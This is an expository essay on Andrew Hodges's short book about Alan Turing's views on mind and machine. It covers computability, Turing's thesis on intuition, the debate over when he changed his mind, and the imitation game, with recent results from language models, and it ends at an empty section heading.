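# Andrew Hodges's "Turing: A Natural Philosopher" (1997) on mind and machine

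## The book and the ideas it starts from

*Turing: A Natural Philosopher* (London, 1997), by the Oxford mathematician Andrew Hodges, is a short book on the thought of Alan Turing (1912–1954). Turing was the English mathematician who set out the principle of the computer in 1936, led the attack on German naval ciphers in the Second World War, and argued after the war that machines could think. The book is about how much of what a mind does a machine could also do, a question that occupied Turing for most of his adult life. Hodges had already told that story in his biography *Alan Turing: The Enigma* (1983), but he tells it differently here.

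In 1996 Ray Monk, the biographer of Wittgenstein and Bertrand Russell, asked Hodges to write a volume on Turing for The Great Philosophers, a series of cheap paperbacks he was editing with Frederic Raphael. The series had a fixed format in which the philosopher's own words took up a large share of each volume. According to *Alan Turing*, Hodges's web page on the book, about half of the book's 58 pages are Turing's text and the other half commentary. An American edition followed in 1999. In 2000 the editors collected twelve of the twenty-four titles in one volume, subtitled *From Socrates to Turing*, which included Turing but not Locke, Hegel or Nietzsche. Orion reissued the book on its own in 2021, according to Hodges's list *My publications on Alan Turing*.

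Turing was an odd choice for such a series. The philosopher Jonathan Rée, reviewing its first dozen titles in Times Higher Education's *Little books on big thinkers* (1998), called him "the most unexpected participant in this parade of great philosophers" and thought Hodges had made the case for him "with resounding success". Rée covers that case briefly, following the familiar line from the logic of the 1930s to the prospect of thinking machines, and does not mention that Hodges had changed his mind. The logician Mike Yates came closer to saying so in the reading list at the end of *What computers can't do* (1998), where he calls the biography the "definitive work" on Turing's life and the little book "a new angle on Turing".

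The biography runs to 587 pages, about twenty times the length of the commentary in the short book. It covers Turing's whole life, including family holidays, letters to a school friend who died young, the code-breaking, and his prosecution for a homosexual offence. The reviewer for the London Review of Books described it as "a study of a hero, an intellectual hero", and noted that every chapter opens with a quotation from Whitman. Hodges wrote the short book to show exactly what Turing wrote, and he describes it as "to some extent" a condensed version of what the biography said about Turing's ideas.

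Besides the condensing, Hodges says, the book "introduced a new view on how they developed". He credits this to the stimulus of two books by Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who holds that the brain does something no computer could do. In the new view, Turing himself left room before the war for mental acts of that kind, but abandoned the idea in about 1941. Hodges, whose own research is in theoretical physics, already knew Penrose's work, and the author's note printed by the bookseller Abbey's calls him "a follower of Roger Penrose". This may bear on his finding a Penrose-like question in the early Turing, although one can follow Penrose in physics without accepting his theory of the mind.

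### Why "natural philosopher"

Natural philosophy is the old name for the study of nature, from before physics and philosophy became separate professions. A reader's review on the Goodreads page for *Turing* quotes the book's aim of overcoming "the twentieth-century chasm between scientific thought and human life". *Alan Turing* (Hodges, 2002), an essay on Turing's place in Cambridge science, explains the label more fully. Hodges writes that he had called Turing a natural philosopher "rather than mathematician" because Turing's inspirations started in chemistry and in "the physics of mind and matter". He names two people behind them, the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington, whose popular books Turing read as a boy, and Christopher Morcom, the school friend who died. Turing pursued these interests through mathematics. Max Newman, the Cambridge topologist who brought Turing to logic, opened his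 memoir of Turing by asking whether he belonged to pure or applied mathematics, but Hodges says Turing never referred to the distinction.

The book's title calls Turing a natural philosopher, but Hodges seems to retract this in his entry on Turing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. There he writes that Turing, who looked for materialist explanations all his life, "was not really a philosopher at all". He calls Turing a mathematician who contributed to philosophy by showing how mathematics and physics could clarify it.

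Taken literally, the two remarks clash, but Hodges is contrasting Turing with a different group in each. In the essay, he calls Turing a natural philosopher rather than a mathematician to distinguish him from pure mathematicians, who did not as a rule care what brains are made of. In the encyclopedia, he calls Turing a mathematician and not a philosopher to distinguish him from professional philosophers, and he complains that Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence stated its main claim more as a manifesto than as an argument. Turing took an old philosophical problem, the relation of mind to matter, and treated it as a question about nature that mathematics might help to settle, so "natural philosopher" is a fair name for him if the stress falls on "natural".

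### Gödel's theorem and Hilbert's question

Several Goodreads readers say they got lost in the book's mathematics. But the book starts from only a few ideas, and the later dispute about Turing depends on their details.

In 1935 Turing attended Newman's lectures, where he learned of an open problem and of a theorem Kurt Gödel had proved in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements, and the rules are so exact that checking a proof takes no judgement. Gödel showed that in any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. He let numbers stand for statements, so that a statement about numbers could also be a statement about what the system proves. He then constructed one that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system".

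If the system proved the statement, it could also prove that the proof exists, because checking a proof is routine arithmetic. But the statement is that no proof exists, so the system would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the statement, which makes the statement true. Such a statement is called a Gödel sentence. Someone outside the system can see that it is true *if* the system is consistent, and that condition matters a good deal in later arguments.

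The open problem was David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem: whether there is a definite method for deciding if any given mathematical statement is provable. Gödel had not answered this. Turing (1936) points out in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* that the opposite of Gödel's result would have answered it at once. If every statement had either a proof or a disproof, one could generate all the theorems in turn until one or the other appeared. Gödel's result ruled out this method, but a cleverer one might still exist. To show that none does, Turing first had to define what a method is.

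### The Turing machine

Turing's answer was a model of a person doing calculations. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did sums, and Turing compared such a person to a machine with a finite number of internal states. The machine scans an endless paper tape, one square at a time. At each step it may print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state, depending only on its present state and the symbol it is scanning. A finite table specifies in advance what it does in each case.

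Turing's first example prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever. It needs four states, and it always meets a blank square.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | move right | 3 |
| 3 | print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | move right | 1 |

The idle moves leave every second square empty, because Turing liked to keep those squares for rough notes. With a decimal point in front, the endless row of digits is a number between 0 and 1 in binary notation. A number is computable if some machine can print it in this way, and adding a whole number makes no difference. π is computable, and so are all the roots of ordinary algebraic equations. Hodges (2007), in *Alan Turing*, a paper on the physical basis of computing, finds it remarkable that one finite package of information is enough to print infinitely many digits, when printing each digit is a task that ends.

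Turing then encoded each table as a number. He wrote every line of the table in a standard form that used seven characters, and replaced the characters with the digits 1 to 7. The machine above becomes a 47-digit number beginning 313325. Every machine has such a "description number", and one can recover the machine from it. Turing was coding operations on numbers as numbers, as Gödel had done with statements about numbers.

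With that coding he could describe a universal machine. Given the coded table of any machine on its tape, the universal machine prints what that machine would have printed. It keeps a running record of what is on the other machine's tape, which square that machine is scanning, and what state it is in. At each step it marks the current state and symbol, finds the matching line in the coded table, and writes out the next record with the changes made. If the line calls for printing a 0 or a 1, it prints that too. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936*, another of Hodges's web pages, stresses that beyond a certain fixed complexity, machines need only more storage to do harder tasks. A modern computer running a program is an electronic version of the same arrangement.

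### The diagonal argument

Some tables make the machine get stuck, or move back and forth forever without printing another digit. Turing called a description number "satisfactory" if its machine keeps printing digits forever. Could a machine identify the satisfactory numbers?

Suppose there were such a tester. We could then list the machines that pass in order of their description numbers, and write the digits each one prints along a row. The first and third rows here are Turing's own examples, and the others are made up for illustration.

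| Machine | 1st digit | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | **0** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

The digits down the diagonal are 0 1 1 0 0, and swapping each one gives 1 0 0 1 1. This new row differs from the first machine's output in the first place, from the second machine's in the second place, and so on down the list, so if it is continued for ever it matches none of the rows.

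So far this is Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century argument that no list can contain every infinite row of digits. Turing then asked whether a machine could print the swapped diagonal, and with the tester it could. The machine would test 1, 2, 3 and so on as description numbers. When it came to the fifth number that passed, for example, it would imitate the machine with that number, as the universal machine does, until the fifth digit appeared, and then print the opposite digit. It would never get stuck, because the tester always produces an answer and any machine that passes is certain to reach the digit it needs.

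But then the new machine prints digits without end, so its own description number passes the test and it has a row in the table. If that is the thousandth row, the thousandth digit it prints must be the opposite of itself, which is impossible. Every part of the construction except the tester is sound, so the tester cannot exist.

Turing worried that this proof, "although perfectly sound", might leave readers feeling that something must be wrong with it. He gave another in which the machine copies the diagonal without swapping anything. This works until the machine reaches its own row, where its instructions amount to "work out what you print here, and print it", so it loops for ever. It therefore fails to print digits without end, as it would have to if the tester were reliable.

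The swapped diagonal is a definite number that no machine can print, so some definable numbers are uncomputable. Because the tester cannot exist, Turing could also prove that no machine can determine in general whether a given machine will ever print a 0. He then showed how to write, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine prints a 0 at some point. A general method for deciding provability would therefore also decide whether any machine ever prints a 0, so no such method can exist, and the answer to Hilbert's question is no. Textbooks now usually state the result in terms of whether a computation ever stops, the "halting problem", and Yates gives a short diagonal proof in that form.

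### A mind following a rule

All this settles Hilbert's question only if Turing's machines cover every definite method. In his boldest argument that they do, Turing considers the mind of a person calculating. He wrote that the person works on squared paper like a child's arithmetic book, and that what they do at any moment depends on the symbols they can see and their "state of mind". They can take in only so much at a glance; nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting. The number of states of mind must also be finite, since otherwise some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. A machine with one internal state for each state of mind can therefore do the person's work.

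Turing also gave a version of his argument for readers who doubted states of mind. In it, the person doing the calculation completes one step at a sitting and leaves a note saying how to continue, so the note replaces the state of mind.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges attaches great importance to the fact that Turing brought the mind into his 1936 argument at all, but adds that so far it was "only a mind following a rule". He therefore resists reading the argument as an early claim that the mind is a machine, though it is easy to read it that way after 1950. Turing's wording supports Hodges, since it covers only the states of mind "which need be taken into account" in computing a number. Turing also mentions "choice machines", which stop at certain points until an outside operator decides how they should continue, but he sets them aside. He does not discuss the rest of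 the mind, so none of this shows that he thought it lay beyond machines.

Turing did come close to the matter once. He considered the sequence of digits that has a 1 in each place whose number is satisfactory and a 0 everywhere else. No machine prints the whole sequence. Turing wrote that a mathematician might still be able to work out any particular stretch, "but not by a uniform process", and that after enough digits "an essentially new method is necessary". He had now completely analysed how a method is followed, but in 1936 he wrote nothing about how a person finds a new one.

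## Intuition, and when Turing changed his mind

In his 1938 doctoral thesis, Turing used the word "intuition" for what a person needs beyond rules. By 1945 he thought that computation could account for everything a mind does. Hodges dates this change of mind to about 1941.

### Will and atoms

Before he had any theory of machines, Turing had wondered what the brain does. In about April 1932 he stayed with the Morcom family, two years after their son Christopher died, and wrote a short private essay headed "Nature of Spirit". The Old Shirburnian Society, his old school's alumni body, prints it in full in *Alan Turing and the ‘Nature of Spirit’*. Turing wrote that scientists used to think complete knowledge of the universe at one moment would let them predict its whole future. He argued that nobody can know the exact state of atoms and electrons, because scientific instruments are made of them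 too, and so the idea that all our actions are predestined breaks down. He thought that the will could "determine the action of the atoms" in some part of the brain, or possibly all over it, and that the rest of the body amplified the effect. Atoms elsewhere probably obeyed the same law, he thought, but seemed to move by pure chance because nothing amplified their action.

In *What would Alan Turing have done after 1954?*, Hodges (2002) takes this to mean that some unknown law of quantum mechanics accounted for the human will, and adds, "Presumably he changed his mind". Turing's essay shows that his first theory of the mind was physical and gave the will a power no machine had. The essay cannot be about uncomputability, which he had not yet defined.

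Turing seems to have lost his faith in spirits well before the war. Cooper (2012), in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, quotes the biography's report of conversations on a voyage back to America in 1937, in which Turing came across as someone who had years earlier accepted Bertrand Russell's view that the world is at some level mechanistic. This fits the biography's early date for his change of mind better than the later date. It does not rule out the later date, because a world could run on fixed laws whose results no Turing machine could calculate, as Penrose believes ours does.

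### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing wrote his thesis at Princeton under the logician Alonzo Church and published it in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. In it he divides mathematical reasoning between two faculties, intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes "spontaneous judgments which are not the result of conscious trains of reasoning" (quoted in Beccuti 2024, *Gödel and Turing on Mathematical Intuition*). Ingenuity helps intuition by arranging propositions, or perhaps drawing figures, so that each intuitive step is hard to doubt.

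One of Beccuti's examples is 7 + 5 = 12, which most people remember. Someone unsure could count up from 7, passing through 8 + 4, 9 + 3 and so on, and a logician could turn the counting into a formal proof that applies one rule repeatedly. Each stage relies less on intuition, until intuition is needed only to accept the axioms and rules. Ingenuity is then needed to pick, from the steps the rules allow, the ones that lead to the theorem.

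Turing pointed out that a mathematician can in theory do without ingenuity. The rules of a formal system let one list everything the system proves, so one can go down the list until the desired theorem turns up, and "ingenuity is replaced by patience". Before Gödel, some people had hoped to eliminate intuition too, by finding a finite set of rules that covered all intuitive judgements. Gödel's theorem ended that hope, because any consistent set of rules leaves a Gödel sentence to be judged by intuition.

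### Adding axioms for ever

The obvious remedy is to add the unproved Gödel sentence as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, so one has to add that too. In his thesis, Turing studied what happens when one keeps adding axioms this way. He wrote that its purpose was to "avoid as far as possible the effects of Gödel's theorem".

In his leading example, Turing starts with a standard system for arithmetic and adds, for every statement F, the axiom "if the system proves F, then F". Anyone who trusts the system will accept these axioms without argument, but they add to what can be proved. When F is the false statement 0 = 1, the axiom means that the system never proves 0 = 1 and is therefore consistent. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. The extended system can prove the original system's consistency, so it can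 also prove the original's Gödel sentence, which is true if the original is consistent.

Repeating this gives a second system, a third, and so on. After infinitely many steps, one can combine the axioms of all these systems and start again from there. Mathematicians use numbers called ordinals to keep counting past infinity in this way, and Turing called the arrangement an "ordinal logic". To use a system far up the sequence, one has to write a formula that stands for the right ordinal. If the formula only appears to do so, what one proves with it may be false. Turing showed that no mechanical method can tell in general which formulas stand for ordinals.

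Turing had not eliminated intuition, but he had some hope of confining it to one kind of step. He wrote that a satisfying logic "cannot be wholly mechanical". But if an ordinal logic reached every truth of the relevant kind, the only non-mechanical steps would be checks that particular formulas stood for ordinals.

Turing found a logic that reached all the true statements almost at once. For any statement, he could construct a formula that stood for an ordinal exactly when the statement was true. But the logic was useless because, as he admitted, checking whether the formula stood for an ordinal was as hard as checking the statement. More natural constructions reached fewer true statements. He also wanted to rank theorems by depth, according to how far up the sequence one had to go to prove them. This requires a logic whose results depend only on the ordinal and not on the formula chosen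 to express it. According to Cooper, Turing found that his logics could have this property or be complete, but not both.

### What the oracle is not

In the same thesis Turing defined the oracle. He was interested in problems of the form "for every number m there is a number n such that…", followed by something a machine can check. One such problem is whether a machine is satisfactory in the 1936 sense, which means that for every m there is a step at which it prints its mth digit. The oracle is an imagined device that answers all such questions on demand, and Turing also imagined machines that can stop and consult it. He declined to describe its nature further, "apart from saying that it cannot be a machine".

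In his memoir of Turing, Newman (1955) came close to equating the oracle with intuition, comparing it to a mathematician "having an idea". Hodges (2000), in *Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose*, thinks this was "perhaps going too far", but gives it some weight because Newman was working with Turing at the time and must have known how he talked about the oracle.

One difficulty is that the oracle is far too powerful. It can immediately determine whether any machine, however complicated, will go on printing digits for ever, which no human being can do. In another way it is not powerful enough, because Turing showed that his diagonal argument also applies to machines that consult the oracle, so none of them can determine in general which such machines are satisfactory. If Gödel's theorem shows that intuition can go beyond any fixed set of rules, then by the same reasoning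 it can go beyond the oracle too.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hodges suggests that Newman's remark better fits a different oracle, mentioned later in the thesis, that recognises which formulas stand for ordinals. This oracle at least does the job that Turing leaves to intuition. But Turing noted that his argument applies to this oracle too, so it would not capture intuition completely either. The logician Piergiorgio Odifreddi went further than Newman in an email that Cooper prints, saying he had the impression that Turing's oracle *was* a human being. Cooper thinks the oracle is beside the point here, and that Turing addresses the mind in the thesis through his treatment of intuition.

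Hodges made a weaker claim in 1997 than in 2007 about how far the thesis committed Turing to a mind that outdoes machines. In the 1997 book he wrote only that Turing "was open to the idea" of a mind whose flashes of intuition seem to go beyond what any Turing machine can do. In his 2007 paper he wrote that Turing's analysis "implied" uncomputable mental steps. The earlier wording is safer. Turing proved that no single mechanical method can pick out all the formulas that stand for ordinals, but a mathematician who correctly picks out some of them, and perhaps gets others wrong, could still be following a method without knowing it. Turing does not discuss this possibility in the thesis, and he never mentions the brain there.

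### 1936 or 1941

The 1983 biography had put the turning point earlier, at the completion of the 1936 paper. Hodges explained in 2000 that he had noticed a difference between the young Turing, who was absorbed by two subjects that cast doubt on a mechanical mind (quantum physics as an explanation of free will, and numbers that no machine can compute), and the later Turing, who was mostly interested in how much machines can do. Hodges inferred that something must have changed, and Turing's discovery of the universal machine gave Turing a good reason to change his mind.

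In the 1997 book the change is slower and comes about five years later. Hodges writes, "My guess is that there was a turning point in about 1941," in a passage the philosopher Jack Copeland quotes in *The Mathematical Objection* (2008). By then, Hodges adds, Turing had been through a bitter struggle with the Enigma cipher used by German U-boats and was beginning to win. Hodges suggests that this was when Turing decided that the computable was broad enough to include everything human brains did, "however creative or original".

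The date when Turing changed his mind affects how one reads his thesis. If he had already turned to the power of machines in 1936, the two years he spent on what machines cannot do look like a detour, which is how the logician Solomon Feferman describes them. If he changed his mind later, those years follow naturally from his earlier work, since he had analysed how the mind follows a rule and went on to study what it does without one.

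### The evidence for 1941

Turing wrote very little about how his ideas developed, and Hodges (2008) concedes in *Alan Turing and the Turing Test* that Turing's writings "do not give a direct answer" about when he changed his mind. The evidence for dating the change to 1941 is circumstantial.

Hodges's case rests mostly on the codebreaking. The Bombe, the electromechanical machine Turing designed with Gordon Welchman, searched for Enigma settings by a logic that Hodges calls "stunning". In another method, Banburismus, people rather than machines followed fixed statistical routines that scored how strongly each clue counted for or against a guess. Turing had turned an expert's judgement into arithmetic, and Hodges thinks this was "perhaps a key step" in persuading him that there was no limit to what one could mechanise. This is convincing as a motive, but the judgements were about ciphers,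 and beating people at weighing clues does not show that a machine can recognise the truth of a Gödel sentence.

From about 1941 Turing also talked to colleagues at Bletchley Park, the codebreaking centre, about machines that could play chess, which Hodges calls a civilian analogue of their secret work. These conversations are the best evidence that Turing was by then thinking about intelligent machines, and their timing fits a change of mind around 1941. But they are poor evidence of what he thought about uncomputability. Chess has a finite number of positions, so a Turing machine with enough time could play it perfectly by brute force. Someone who believed in uncomputable intuition could therefore still design a chess machine.

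According to Hodges, Turing began using the word "brain" with his colleagues in 1941, and by the end of the war he was describing his plans for a computer as "building a brain". Hodges makes much of the word's absence from Turing's pre-war work on logic, but that absence is not very surprising in a thesis on mathematical logic, and Turing had already used the word in 1932, when he located the will in the brain. His talk of building a brain was new during the war, but it dates from 1944 or 1945 in Hodges's accounts, so it is weak evidence for dating his change of mind to 1941.

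Two smaller clues come from a report Turing wrote in 1948. To illustrate the ordinary meaning of "mechanical", he quoted a theological book by Dorothy Sayers that he had been reading at Bletchley Park in 1941. Hodges thinks Turing was probably already enjoying the paradox of an intelligent machine at the time. He may be right, but people often remember a useful passage years after reading it. In the same report Turing wrote that "up to 1940" people had used only very limited machinery, which encouraged the belief that machines could do only straightforward and repetitive jobs. He must have been thinking of the Bombe, which he could not mention. His remark dates a change in machinery, and by implication a change in what a well-informed person ought to believe about it, but he does not say that he had shared the old belief.

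Some of Hodges's own material points to a wartime change later than 1941. In 1943 Turing discussed machine intelligence with the American engineer Claude Shannon. In the same year Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a logical model of nerve cells that drew on Turing's idea of computability, and Hodges lists this kind of work as another possible influence. By early 1946 Turing was writing that a machine might play very good chess if it were allowed occasional serious mistakes, a remark that makes sense only in the light of his post-war reply to Gödel. So the shift, if there was one, came between the thesis and the end of 1945. In his 2007 paper Hodges says only that it happened "at some point", and does not mention 1941.

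### Copeland's objection

Copeland, who had already quarrelled with Hodges over whether an oracle could be a kind of machine, denies that Turing changed his mind. He writes that there is "no textual evidence whatever" for such a change, and that Turing's statements in 1936 and 1939 are perfectly consistent with those he made after the war.

Copeland's best evidence is the passage in the 1936 paper about an uncomputable sequence of digits, where Turing says that a mathematician who wants more of them will need "an essentially new method". Turing says nearly the same thing in a 1947 lecture: no machine can decide which formulas of certain logical systems are provable, but a mathematician faced with the problem "would search around and find new methods of proof". Copeland credits Gualtiero Piccinini, who wrote about these passages in 2003, with discussing the 1936 one before him. The passages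 show that Turing's picture of what mathematicians do hardly changed in eleven years, but not that he explained it the same way throughout. After the war he argued that a machine could learn to find new methods. In 1936 he does not say whether one could, which is consistent with both his later view and the view that Hodges attributes to him.

Copeland also quotes two wartime letters from Turing to Newman. In one, Turing considers replacing his word "intuition" with Newman's "inspiration", but decides to keep his own. He adds that since no system covers every method of proof, "not one but many methods of checking up are needed". In the other, he complains that Newman seems to have a single fixed machine in mind, whose failures mathematicians would have to accept. Turing prefers to think of many machines, each allowing a different set of proofs. A mathematician can bring what is provable as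 close as they like to what is true by choosing a suitable machine, and that choice takes intuition.

The letters are too early to show whether he changed his mind in 1941. Robin Gandy, Turing's student, wrote suggested dates on them, according to *AMT/D/2* in the Turing Digital Archive. He dated the letter from King's College "Early 1940?" and two from Bletchley to March and April of that year. If Turing still gave intuition this role in the spring of 1940, that fits poorly with the biography's date of 1936 but is consistent with the book's date of 1941.

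Peter Hilton, a mathematician who worked with Turing on naval Enigma and was one of his closest friends there, told Copeland that if Turing was undergoing so dramatic a change, "he concealed the fact very effectively". Hilton also objected to Hodges's description of the work: he would never have said that the codebreakers carried out mechanical methods "unthinkingly", or that the results were unforeseen. This second objection is more damaging, because Hodges's guess depends on how the work seemed to the people doing it. The first is weaker because Turing could have stopped believing in uncomputable intuition without telling his friends, particularly if he had never told them that he believed in it.

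Copeland is closer to Hodges in his account of Turing than his tone suggests. He takes from the letters what he calls the "multi-machine picture" of the mind, in which a mathematician is equivalent to some Turing machine at any given stage and becomes a different, more powerful one by learning a new method of proof. Copeland says that before the war Turing was content to leave aside how a person gets from one machine to the next. Afterwards the word "intuition" disappears from Turing's writing and he talks about learning instead. Hodges thinks these facts show Turing first leaving a question open and later closing it, with "initiative" replacing "intuition", while Copeland thinks they show an idea developing.

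Their real disagreement is over whether Turing ever closed it. Gödel saw the difficulty when he considered a race of machines, each improving on the last. If the plan by which they develop is itself mechanical, he told the logician Hao Wang, "then the whole race can be summarised in one machine", and his theorem applies to that machine. If the plan is not mechanical, it includes something uncomputable. Copeland thinks Turing might have accepted the second alternative and attributed the uncomputability to chance, since he wanted learning machines to include a random element. In that case he had no belief in an uncomputable mind to renounce, in 1941 or at any other time. However, the source of randomness that Turing suggested in 1950 was the digits of π, which a Turing machine can print.

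## Turing's materialism: thought as computation

According to Orion Books's description of the 1997 book, Turing came to argue that computers could perform all the operations of the mind. Hodges set out the reasoning in texts he wrote a few years later. The first premise is that a discrete-state machine can match whatever matters in the brain's action. The second is that a universal machine with enough storage can imitate any discrete-state machine. The third is that the fair way to judge intelligence is from outside, by what someone or something says and does. If all three hold, a suitably programmed computer can be intelligent.

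### The brain as a finite machine

A discrete-state machine moves by definite steps among a finite number of distinct states. A coin-operated turnstile, for example, is either locked or open. A coin opens it, and a push locks it again. A table with four entries, one for each combination of state and input, describes its behaviour completely.

The brain does not look like a discrete machine, because many of its quantities vary smoothly. In 1948 Turing classed it with the telephone as a continuous machine, but wrote that one could probably treat it as discrete. In 1950 he answered the same objection by saying that a program can approximate the nervous system as closely as one likes. Hodges remarks that Turing "simply asserts" this. The whole argument depends on this conjecture about the brain.

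Turing also took the machine to be finite. He estimated that a limited simulation of intelligence would need about 10^9 bits of storage, or 125 megabytes. A store of that size has 2^(10^9) possible states, a number about 300 million digits long, so finiteness is hardly a restriction in practice. Mathematically, though, Turing's model of the brain uses only a tiny part of what is computable. As Hodges points out, a machine's table can absorb a tape of limited length, so the model needs no tape.

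The premise about universal machines is a theorem. It guarantees that a program for imitating the brain exists if the brain is the right kind of machine, but it does not show how to find the program or how long it would take to run. In a 1952 BBC discussion that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020) quotes in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Newman said that a program to analyse chess completely would take an hour or so to write and thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty, but he took some comfort from the fact that brains think in a reasonable time.

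Turing's premise that a machine should be judged from outside rests on fairness. People have no direct access to one another's minds and judge them by what they observe, so he thought it unfair to demand more of a machine. Someone could reject this premise and deny that a computer thinks, while still granting that it could do everything a brain does. A program might also converse well without working at all like a brain, and its success would then be no evidence about brains.

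### What is new in this materialism

In an encyclopedia entry he submitted in 2001, Hodges calls Turing's model a "twentieth-century renovation of materialist philosophy". Materialists had long held that thoughts are something matter does, which suggests studying the matter. Turing held that mental states are best described at the level of a discrete-state machine, by which state the system is in and which states it can go to next. A brain and a cabinet of electronic valves could in principle have the same table of states and transitions.

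The universal machine also removes an old argument against materialism. Gonçalves (2020), in *Machines will think*, a doctoral thesis on Turing's imitation game, traces the argument to Descartes. In 1637 Descartes held that each mechanism can do only one kind of job, so no machine could behave sensibly in every situation, as people do. He attributed this human ability to a rational soul. A universal machine, however, is a single mechanism that can do more than one kind of job.

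None of this implies that brains are built like computers. A computer of Turing's day had a central unit that carried out instructions one at a time, and he never supposed that the brain had one. If thinking is equivalent to the operation of some discrete-state machine, however it is arranged, a computer can run a program that imitates it. Hodges therefore thinks that critics don't refute this view by pointing out that the brain has a different structure. They would have to show that no discrete-state machine can match what the brain does.

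Daylight (2023), in *True Turing*, rejects the materialist label and argues that Turing was an idealist, in the tradition of Cambridge thinkers who held that mathematical symbols could never capture the whole of reality. Daylight cites Turing's early reading of Eddington and the astronomer James Jeans, and a 1933 talk in which Turing called a purely logical view of mathematics inadequate. This evidence fits Hodges's account of the young Turing, who wrote an essay on spirit and was interested in free will, but it is weak evidence about Turing's views when he wrote the post-war papers.

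### Discipline and initiative

On the first page of his 1950 manual for the Manchester computer, Turing wrote that such machines do what a human operator could do by rule while working "in a disciplined but unintelligent manner". In the same year he hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields. Hodges sees here the core of Turing's problem of how unintelligent steps can add up to intelligence.

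In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report he wrote for the National Physical Laboratory in 1948, Turing argued that intelligence requires both discipline and initiative. A universal machine already has discipline, since it does exactly what its program specifies. Initiative is whatever else intelligence needs, and Turing's main idea was that it could come from a program nobody had consciously designed.

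One way to get such a program was to train an "unorganised machine", a network of simple logical components. Turing suggested that a human infant's cortex is a machine of this kind and that rewards and punishments could educate it. In one of his simple examples, he trained a network until it was organised much like the ACE, the computer he had designed for the Laboratory. His networks lacked the layers of later neural networks. He also proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search", which anticipated later genetic algorithms, where a computer varies and selects candidate programs.

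The 1950 paper develops the idea of training into the "child machine", a fairly simple program that a teacher educates. Turing expected the teacher to know little about its inner workings. He used this against an objection he named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In 1951 he said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he would be inclined to say the machine had originated something. He admitted that surprise alone proves little, since machines often surprised him through his own carelessness in predicting what they would do.

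Hodges insists that all these methods stay within the computable, because people now often call a program "non-algorithmic" when they mean only that nobody planned it in detail. A network under training changes by fixed rules applied to its present state and the signals it receives, and a universal machine can follow those rules. Turing intended to put the network on a computer, program the "teaching policies" as well, and look in later like an "inspector of schools". If a human does the teaching, the result is computable only if the teacher's contribution is, so the argument again depends on the premise about the brain.

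The date when Turing first had these ideas matters for Hodges's account of his change of mind. In a later article, *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves finds no mention of machine learning in Turing's records before November 1946, when a newspaper interviewed Turing together with the physicist Douglas Hartree, who denied that computers could think for themselves. Three months later Turing told the London Mathematical Society that he wanted a machine that could learn from experience. On the written record alone, then, Turing reached his conviction before he had the means to justify it. However, Proudfoot cites Donald Michie, who worked at Bletchley Park and recalled in 2002 that he, Turing and Jack Good had discussed the child machine there during the war. If Michie remembered correctly, Turing already had something to replace intuition when, on Hodges's account, he gave it up.

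### Fair play for machines

In his 1947 lecture, Turing called for "fair play" for machines, complaining that people expected a machine to be infallible when human mathematicians are not. Hodges regards the imitation game as the same principle with dramatic detail added.

The earliest version of the game, in the 1948 report, used chess. A weak player, C, sits in one room and exchanges moves with an opponent in another. C has to decide whether the opponent is another weak player or a "paper machine", a person who works out each move by following written rules. Turing said he had tried a similar experiment, and that C might find it quite difficult to tell.

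Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaces chess with conversation. He asks whether machines can think, but refuses to answer by looking at how people use the words, since that would amount to an opinion poll. Instead, he describes a party game in which a man and a woman, out of sight, answer an interrogator's questions in writing. The man tries to pass for the woman, and she tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Hodges takes the intended contest to be between a computer and a human, each trying to convince the judge that it is the human.

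Turing forecast that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The machine would therefore have to deceive at least three interrogators in ten. This figure is a prediction, though people often treat it as a pass mark. Proudfoot notes that by Turing's own standard, the machine does well if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man does in the party game.

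The forecast came true about twenty-five years late. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each interrogator exchange text messages with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then say which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a human-like persona, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56 per cent of the time with the same instructions. GPT-4o, without them, managed 21 per cent, slightly below the 23 per cent of ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. A program has now met the standard set by the premise about judging from outside, at least for five minutes, so anyone who still denies that it thinks has to reject that standard. The result does not test the premise about the brain, since nobody made these programs by copying one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture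 that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning". This result is more relevant to initiative. It shows that computation can produce original mathematics, which removes one reason for thinking that the brain must do something more, though it does not show that the brain produces mathematics by computation.

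### Hodges's criticisms of the game

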